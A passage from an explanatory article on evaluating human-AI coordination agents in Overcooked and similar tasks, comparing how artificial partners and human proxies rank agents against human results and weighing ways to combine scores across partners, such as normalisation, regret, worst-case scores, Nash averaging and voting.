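| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |
| | People | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |

The full order didn't hold in any of the three kitchens, though TrajDiv came last every time. The winner held only in Coordination Ring.

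The change in Asymmetric Advantages means little because the best and worst methods differ by about a third of a soup when paired with people. TrajDiv and HSP also have exactly the same published mean and standard deviation in the second position, which looks like a copying error.

On Counter Circuit, MEP scored 3 points more than HSP with the proxy, a gap the study treats as a tie, while people scored 21 points more with HSP, or one extra soup per game. So the proxy failed to reveal a difference that mattered, which is not quite the same as ranking the wrong agent first. When playing with people, HSP passed onions over the counter more often than the other agents did. The cloned proxy probably gives an agent few chances to do this.

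The difference did appear with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the middle counter. HSP averaged 148 points with this partner and MEP averaged 111. HSP also ranked first in this kitchen with two other scripted partners, which left onions or dishes on any counter.

However, scripted partners can exaggerate the differences between agents. In another kitchen, Distant Tomato, onion soup is the efficient choice, but either soup earns points. With a script that only put tomatoes in the pots, HSP averaged 278 points and the other three agents between 16 and 23. With people trying to score highly, HSP averaged 319, slightly below the others' 322 to 336. The other agents did spoil tomato soups by adding onions, a real weakness, but it lost these players few points. Participants still generally agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen, so scores with a designed partner may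 be a better guide to people's preferences than to their scores.

### A designed set that got the order wrong

ZSC-Eval's results agreed with people's, but a later study that used its method of choosing partners did not find the same agreement. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work out how to respond to a partner from the pair's recent games. They scored it in Coordination Ring with ten designed partners, then with 36 people, who each played eight games in a row with every agent. BC in the table is an agent that copies the moves of trained AI agents, not of people.

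| Agent | Return with designed partners | Return with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| BC | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP ranked first with the designed partners but last with people, and the rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.40. With the designed partners, the top three agents' scores are too close to separate, especially as HSP's score varied by about 10 points between training runs. Those partners showed only that BC was worse than the rest, and even this did not hold with people, who scored about 10 points more with BC than with HSP.

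HSP's training partners resemble the designed ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, since CooT learned from games with HSP's training partners too.

Scores with the designed partners matched the human results better when the researchers averaged them over five kitchens. CooT came first on that average, with 68.8 points to HSP's 56.2. A developer who relied on the average would therefore have picked the agent that people did best with in Coordination Ring. Testing with the designed partners in Coordination Ring alone would have led to a different choice. Perhaps the wider average measures a general ability to adapt, which also helps agents play with people. But people played in only one kitchen, so the match could also be luck.

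In Coordination Ring, people scored higher with MEP than with HSP in ZSC-Eval, HSP's own study and the CooT study. MEP also scored higher with the proxies in ZSC-Eval and HSP's own study. With the designed partners, MEP scored higher in ZSC-Eval, but the two agents were nearly level in the CooT study. The proxy was less reliable in Counter Circuit, where proxy and human scores ranked the same two agents differently in ZSC-Eval, HSP's own study and the study by Biswas and colleagues, although not always in the same direction.

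### When the new method wins everywhere

In three other studies, as in Strouse and colleagues' 2021 study, the agent that ranked first with artificial partners also ranked first with people. These three studies give less information about how the other agents ranked.

*PECAN* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent with partners that blend several policies, and had it estimate each partner's level of skill. The agent came first with a human proxy in all five standard kitchens. It also came first with 15 people, but the human scores are averages over the kitchens, so they don't show how the agents scored or ranked in any one kitchen. Of the other methods, only MEP played with the same 15 people. The scores for the rest came from an earlier study, so the only new comparison with people is between PECAN and MEP.

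Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, used a model called GAMMA to generate new training partners. They built versions of it from the partner pools of FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. Each version beat the method it was built on, both with a human proxy and with 80 people, but the gains were larger with people. The human tests used Counter Circuit and a harder variant with tomatoes. In the harder variant, adding GAMMA raised MEP's score with people from 64 to 88.

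Liang and colleagues excluded agents trained with a cloned human from their proxy test, because these agents could score well by exploiting habits that the training clone and the test proxy share. Yet when paired with people, one such agent was the best of the existing methods in the harder kitchen. A leaderboard based on a proxy has to either leave out agents trained with a very similar partner or accept a bias in their favour.

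CECP is an agent that trains with many partners in many randomly generated kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that CECP had the highest average score in cross-play and with a human proxy over the five standard kitchens, none of which it had trained in. It also had the highest average with 73 people, but that average covers only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so its level can't be compared with the artificial partners' averages. The study did not test the self-play agent with people, so the full ranking with artificial partners can't be compared with a human one.

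These agreements are probably a favourable sample. In each case, the winner was the researchers' own new method. Researchers tend to recruit people after a method has done well in simulation, and a method that beat its rivals with the proxy but lost with people is less likely to be published as a success. A new method that is far ahead of older ones is also the easiest for any partner set to rank correctly. Choosing between two good agents is harder, and the proxy failed to do this correctly for HSP and MEP in Counter Circuit.

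### What would settle each claim

**Same winner.** One contest gives one yes or no, and with four agents a random choice is right a quarter of the time. Researchers would need dozens of contests, naming the artificial winner in each before anyone recruits participants. They should also measure what a wrong choice costs. If $e_A$ is the agent that the artificial partners choose, the loss is

$$L=\max_e J_H(e)-J_H(e_A).$$

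In HSP's original study, choosing an agent by its proxy score would have led to a human score about 3 points below the best in Asymmetric Advantages, 21 points below in Counter Circuit and equal to the best in Coordination Ring. In the CooT study, choosing by the designed partners' scores in Coordination Ring would have lost 23 points, more than a third of the best human score. A developer could accept a loss of 3 points but not one of 23. Picking the highest of several noisy human averages makes the loss look larger than it is, so one group of people should identify the best agent and another should measure the loss.

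To test whether artificial partners rank agents in the same order as people do, a study would need about 30 agents for an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.6. This estimate uses a standard approximation that treats the two correlations as independent. Since 30 agents are too many for one person to play with properly in one sitting, each person could play with a few chosen at random. The agents should be fairly close in ability. If they range from agents that act at random to experts, almost any partner set will produce a high correlation, for the same reason that self-play raised every figure in ZSC-Eval. The study should also include several training runs of each method and report how well two halves of the human sample agree.

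To test whether agents get the same scores with artificial partners as with people, the games have to match in length, speed, starting positions and practice. HSP's original study inserted seven idle steps before each of its agents' moves when they played with people, because participants found the agents too fast. It also let people get to know the agents first. The agents scored higher with people than with artificial partners throughout, but because of these changes, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the partners themselves.

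Once the conditions match, researchers should set a tolerance in advance, such as half a soup, and show that every agent's scores with artificial partners and with people differ by no more than that. Checking one agent is not enough. In the CooT study, HSP's two scores were within a point of each other, while BC's score nearly doubled with people.

In the published scores, the difference between playing with the proxy and playing with people varies by agent, so adding a constant to the proxy scores wouldn't correct it. In Counter Circuit, MEP scored 26 points higher with people than with the proxy, FCP 29, HSP 50 and TrajDiv 52.

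## How to combine results from many partners

Two researchers can run the same games with the same partners and still disagree about which agent did better, because they can combine each agent's scores into a single number in different ways. Suppose agents X and Y each play with the same three partners, and each score is an average of Overcooked points, at 20 points per soup.

| Partner | Best response's return | X's return | Y's return | X, normalised | Y, normalised |
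|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 200 | 160 | 110 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Partner 2 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Partner 3 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| *Mean* | | 70.7 | 68.0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

X has the higher mean return, but Y has the higher mean normalised return and a better worst case. Its lowest normalised return is 0.55, compared with 0.30 for X.

Both means count every partner once, but the raw mean gives Partner 1 more influence because a pair can earn more points with it. Write $b_p$ for the best response's return with partner $p$. Then

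$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_p J(e,p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_p b_p\cdot\frac{J(e,p)}{b_p},$$

so ranking agents by raw mean is the same as ranking them by normalised return with weights proportional to $b_p$. Partner 1 gets 59% of the weight, Partner 2 gets 29% and Partner 3 gets 12%.

Duplicate partners can have the same effect. If the evaluator adds two copies of Partner 1, that partner fills three of the five places, and X leads Y on the normalised mean by 0.62 to 0.59. X beats Y by 0.25 with Partner 1 and trails by 0.30 with each of the others, so X leads whenever Partner 1 has more than about 55% of the weight, however the rest is divided.

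The choice of summary matters less when the same agents do well with every partner. In the football exercise that Wang and colleagues used, ranking seven methods by goals gives the same order as ranking them by normalised return, apart from ties.

### What normalising corrects

Wang and colleagues call their normalised score Best Response Proximity, or BR-Prox:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(e,P)=\underset{p\in P}{\mathrm{Aggr}}\;\frac{J(e,p)}{J(\widehat{BR}(p),\,p)}.$$

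$\widehat{BR}(p)$ is the estimated best response to partner $p$, and Aggr is the rule that combines the ratios, such as a mean or median. Dividing allows for weak partners and also gives each return a reference point, because a return of 70 points could be excellent or poor on its own.

Dividing can also reveal weaknesses that raw returns don't show. Y earns the most points with Partner 1 but also falls furthest short of the best response with that partner. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ZSC-Eval, where existing methods had lower BR-Prox with the stronger half of the partners (the "experts") than with the "moderate" half.

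Those halves are based on how well each partner plays with a copy of itself, so they don't separate partners purely by skill. A partner trained to avoid serving soup may score very little with its copy and still be an excellent cook beside someone who serves. Some of the "moderate" partners may therefore be specialists.

Normalising has drawbacks too. A normalised score doesn't show how many soups to expect, and it magnifies small differences with weak partners. One extra soup in every second game adds 0.05 to an agent's score with Partner 1 but 0.25 to its score with Partner 3, so a little luck with Partner 3 can decide which of two closely matched agents ranks higher.

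Regret is the best response's return minus the agent's own. X's regrets are 40, 60 and 28, for a mean of 42.7, and Y's are 90, 30 and 16, for a mean of 45.3. X is ahead by 2.7 points, the same as its lead on raw returns, so subtracting from the best response's return doesn't have the same effect as dividing by it. *ROTATE* (2025), which introduced the training method of that name, states the general result that maximising return is equivalent to minimising regret when the set of partners and their weights are fixed.

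### The interquartile mean

For the Aggr step, Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *JaxAHT* uses the plain mean, so normalised scores from the two benchmarks would not be comparable even with identical partners.

Researchers in this field adopted the interquartile mean from single-agent benchmarks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended it for researchers who can do only a few training runs on each task. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, which one extreme result can dominate. For example, two agents for Atari video games had normalised scores above 50 on a single game. The interquartile mean also improves on the median, which doesn't change if an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks, and it needs fewer runs than the median to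 detect the same improvement.

The argument for discarding extreme scores is weaker when averaging over partners. A best response to a partner gets the maximum score of 1, so extremely high scores shouldn't occur unless someone has badly underestimated how well a best response performs. The discarded low scores may be real failures with particular partners, which an evaluator usually wants to know about.

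The interquartile mean can hide a very low score with one partner. If we add a Partner 4, with whom X's normalised return is 0.40 and Y's is zero, the plain mean now favours X, by 0.475 to 0.463. The interquartile mean drops each agent's best and worst scores and favours Y, by 0.575 to 0.40. Y's interquartile mean would still be 0.575 if it had scored 0.50 with Partner 4.

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the score with a 95% confidence interval and the interquartile range, which shows where the middle half of the scores lie. The interquartile range helps, but it leaves out the same extremes as the interquartile mean, so an agent can fail completely with one partner in five without the failure showing up in either.

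*JaxAHT* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the results within each partner, so they show how much the average might change if researchers repeated the experiment with the same partners. With enough repetitions, the interval around X's average of 0.50 would become very narrow, even though X's scores would still range from 0.30 to 0.80 across partners.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about training runs. In one of their control tasks, 30 of 100 runs failed, and even a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean did not include the failures. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. The same measure can be applied to partners, but with 20 partners the 5th percentile is close to the lowest score, so an evaluator might as well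 report the lowest score and name the partner.

### When an agent beats the best response

By definition, no agent can earn more with a partner than the true best response, but an agent can earn more than the estimated best return if that estimate is too low. If the evaluator estimates the best response's return with Partner 1 at 120 instead of 200, X's normalised return with that partner becomes 160/120, or 1.33.

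An estimate that is too low for a partner inflates every agent's score with that partner and gives the partner too much influence on the ranking. When the estimate for Partner 1 is too low, X's advantage over Y with that partner grows from 0.25 to 0.42, and Y's lead on the overall mean shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06.

*JaxAHT* ran into this problem despite a fairly careful procedure. For each test partner, the researchers trained an agent with PPO for 10 million steps, with that partner alone. They then paired each partner with all of these agents and took the highest return as the estimate. For some hand-written foraging partners, they could program the optimal teammate instead of estimating. Some agents in the main benchmark still beat the estimates, even though they had never trained with the test partners.

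The researchers think the benchmark agents learned general skills from training with varied partners, while a best response trained with one difficult partner may never learn to play well. Extra practice may also be part of the explanation, because the benchmark agents trained for at least three times as many steps, though they divided those steps among many partners.

For the benchmark, the researchers raised each estimate to the best return any agent had achieved with that partner. In the example, the estimate for Partner 1 rises from 120 to 160. X's score with Partner 1 falls to 1.00 and Y's to 0.69, and the overall means become 0.57 for X and 0.66 for Y. The true means are 0.50 and 0.62, so the correction removes much but not all of the error.

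This repair is sensible and better than capping scores at 1, which would fix X's score but leave Y's inflated at 0.92. But the result depends on which agents are tested. If the evaluator had tested only Y, its 110 points would not have exceeded the estimate of 120, and nobody would have noticed that the estimate was too low. If a later agent earns 180 with Partner 1, the scores of X and Y fall again, although neither agent has changed. Picking the highest of many noisy averages can also push an estimate above the true value. Readers can recalculate the scores if a paper reports the raw returns and the estimates it divided them by.

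*JaxAHT* suggests training each best response from agents that already cooperate well instead of from scratch. More accurate best-response estimates would also help check the finding about expert partners. If the estimates are too low more often for weak or erratic partners, the methods' scores with moderate partners are too high, and part of the gap between moderate and expert partners comes from the measurement. Nobody has shown that this happened in ZSC-Eval.

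### Weights from expected use

A developer who knows how often an agent will meet each partner can weight the scores by those frequencies. If 40% of games will be with Partner 1 and 30% with each of the others, X will average 79.6 points and Y 72.2. But on normalised returns with the same weights, Y will average 0.61 and X 0.53.

A developer who only wants to make as much soup as possible should choose X, because the weighted raw return is exactly what the agent will earn. Normalised returns suit a developer who wants every user to get a similar share of what is possible for them. Losing half of Partner 3's potential 40 points then matters as much as losing half of Partner 1's 200. More data won't settle which kind of return to use, because the choice depends on what the agent is for.

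The usual objection is that nobody knows the weights. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) point out in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that training for one fixed mixture of partners guarantees the best result only for that mixture. Equal weights are also a guess about the mixture. An evaluator who is unsure can at least report the break-even point. If Partner 1 will clearly account for less than half of all games, the normalised ranking of X and Y holds.

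Weights chosen after the results are in deserve suspicion, because either agent in the example can win with weights that sound reasonable.

### The worst case

When the weights are unknown, an agent can also be judged by its score with its worst partner. Y's normalised average is at least 0.55 under any mixture of the three partners, while X's could be as low as 0.30. Adding copies of a partner doesn't change either minimum.

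But there are several ways to define the worst case. Villin and colleagues use lowest return and largest regret, and the two disagree about X and Y:

| Measure | X | Y | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 12 | 24 | Y |
| Lowest normalised return | 0.30 | 0.55 | Y |
| Largest regret | 60 | 90 | X |

Y has the largest regret because it scores 90 points below the maximum available with Partner 1. Regret with Partner 3 cannot exceed 40.

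Villin and colleagues recommend using the lowest return when falling below some level would be unacceptable, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Regret is also more useful when even the best response to one partner earns nothing. Every agent then has a lowest return of zero, so that measure can't be used to distinguish between agents. Every agent's regret with that partner is also zero, so comparisons based on regret depend on the other partners.

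For developers who know neither the partners nor the weights, *ROTATE* argues for training an agent to minimise its largest regret across all competent teammates. The restriction to competent teammates is necessary because an evaluator could otherwise include a partner that cooperates only after an arbitrary secret signal. The best response to that partner would give the signal and do well, but every other agent would have a huge regret, so the test would not measure ordinary teamwork.

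The main weakness of any worst-case score is that it depends on a single partner. One faulty partner program in a set of 30 can determine every agent's result. A worst-case score is also noisier than an average, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the agent's true worst score. The guarantee that an agent will do at least this well applies only to mixtures of the partners in the set, so the agent could score lower with a new partner.

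### Methods that discount duplicates

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues aimed to let evaluators add any test without biasing the result. In their example, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variation of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. Partners in a cooperation test play the same role as the tasks in this example.

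Their method, Nash averaging, works out the weights from the scores:

1. Imagine a game between two players. One chooses a mixture of agents to make the average score as high as possible, and the other chooses a mixture of partners to make it as low as possible.
2. Find an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their mixture. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
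3. Score every agent with the equilibrium weights on the partners.

For the normalised returns of X and Y, the equilibrium puts about 55% of the weight on Partner 1, 45% on Partner 3 and none on Partner 2. Two extra copies of Partner 1 would share its 55% and leave the agents' scores unchanged, which is the protection Balduzzi and colleagues wanted. However, X and Y tie at 0.57, because the player choosing partners settles on the weight for Partner 1 at which the two agents break even. The method also ignores all the evidence from Partner 2, which has zero weight.

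This also happens in larger evaluations. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games. The method used only four of the games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that acts at random, they got a different four-way tie, based on four games that included only one of the original four. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is adversarial and takes control away from users, who may have good reason to prefer other weights.

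The protection against copies also has limits. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that some extensions of Nash averaging to games with more than two players don't guarantee it. Partners are also rarely exact copies. Two self-play agents trained with different seeds may follow nearly the same strategy and still produce slightly different scores.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) deals with near-copies by weighting tests according to the distance between them. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance, and a formula then divides the weight so that tests close together share some of it. Every test keeps a positive weight, and a small change to a test changes the weights only slightly. With three copies of Partner 1 and two quite different partners, the copies would share about a third of the weight, which would restore Y's lead of roughly 0.62 to 0.50.

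Unlike Nash averaging, this approach gives every partner some weight and sets the weights without using the agents' results. But Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the evaluator. Two cooks who idle in different ways would be near-copies under a distance based on best responses, but separate tests under one based on movements.

All these methods assume that duplicates are an accident of how someone assembled the set. If 60% of an agent's future partners will play like Partner 1, then such partners should fill three of the set's five places, and discounting the copies makes the score less accurate.

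### Letting partners vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each test as a voter that ranks the agents. Partner 1 ranks X above Y, and Partners 2 and 3 rank Y above X, so Y wins by two votes to one.

Voting has the advantage of needing no best-response estimates. Partner 1 votes for the same agent whether its best response earns 120 or 200, because dividing both agents' returns by the same positive number can't change which is higher. An evaluator could also combine results from Hanabi and Overcooked without putting the scores on a common scale.

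It doesn't solve the problem of duplicate partners. Two extra copies of Partner 1 add two votes, so X wins three to two. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a method that ignores copies wouldn't let evaluators give an important test more weight.

Some voting rules protect against duplicate agents, which matters when researchers submit several versions of one method. Suppose someone enters a near-copy of Y that does slightly better than Y with Partner 3 and slightly worse with the others. If each partner votes only for the agent it scores best with, the copy takes Partner 3's vote from Y. X, Y and the copy then tie with one vote each, so Y no longer wins. Rules that compare agents in pairs can avoid this. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour, does so by finding a probability distribution over agents that no other distribution would beat in a vote.

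Votes also don't reflect the size of a difference, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge. Y would still win the example two to one if it beat X by a single point with Partners 2 and 3 and scored nothing with Partner 1. Chance can decide a vote when scores are that close, so evaluators would need to measure the uncertainty in each vote. The result is also purely relative, so the winner might do badly with every partner.

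### Publishing every score

An evaluator can avoid choosing a summary by publishing each agent's score with each partner. Readers can then apply their own weights, look up the worst case, remove a partner they distrust or check how a duplicate partner affects the ranking.

With many partners, a graph is easier to read than a long table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends performance profiles, which show the share of results above each possible score. For $n$ partners and one result with each, the profile is

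$$F_e(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{p:\frac{J(e,p)}{b_p}>\tau\right\},$$

where # means "the number of". Y scores above 0.5 with all three partners, and X with only one. Above 0.75, X still has that one partner and Y has none. The two curves therefore cross, and neither agent is better at every level. If one curve lay above the other throughout, the first agent would have the higher mean and the higher median, and its worst score would be at least as good.

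A profile still doesn't show which partner produced which score. It also weights partners the way the partner set does, so including Partner 1 twice would change both curves. In Hanabi, where two agents with almost equal means had very different medians, a profile would show how often each agent failed but not with which partners. A table organised by kind of partner keeps that information.

A developer with full results still has to decide which agent to release. Full results also make it easy to find a flattering comparison afterwards, because with 30 partners and a handful of summaries, most agents will come first on something. Researchers can prevent this by naming their main summary before they run the test and publishing the remaining scores with it.
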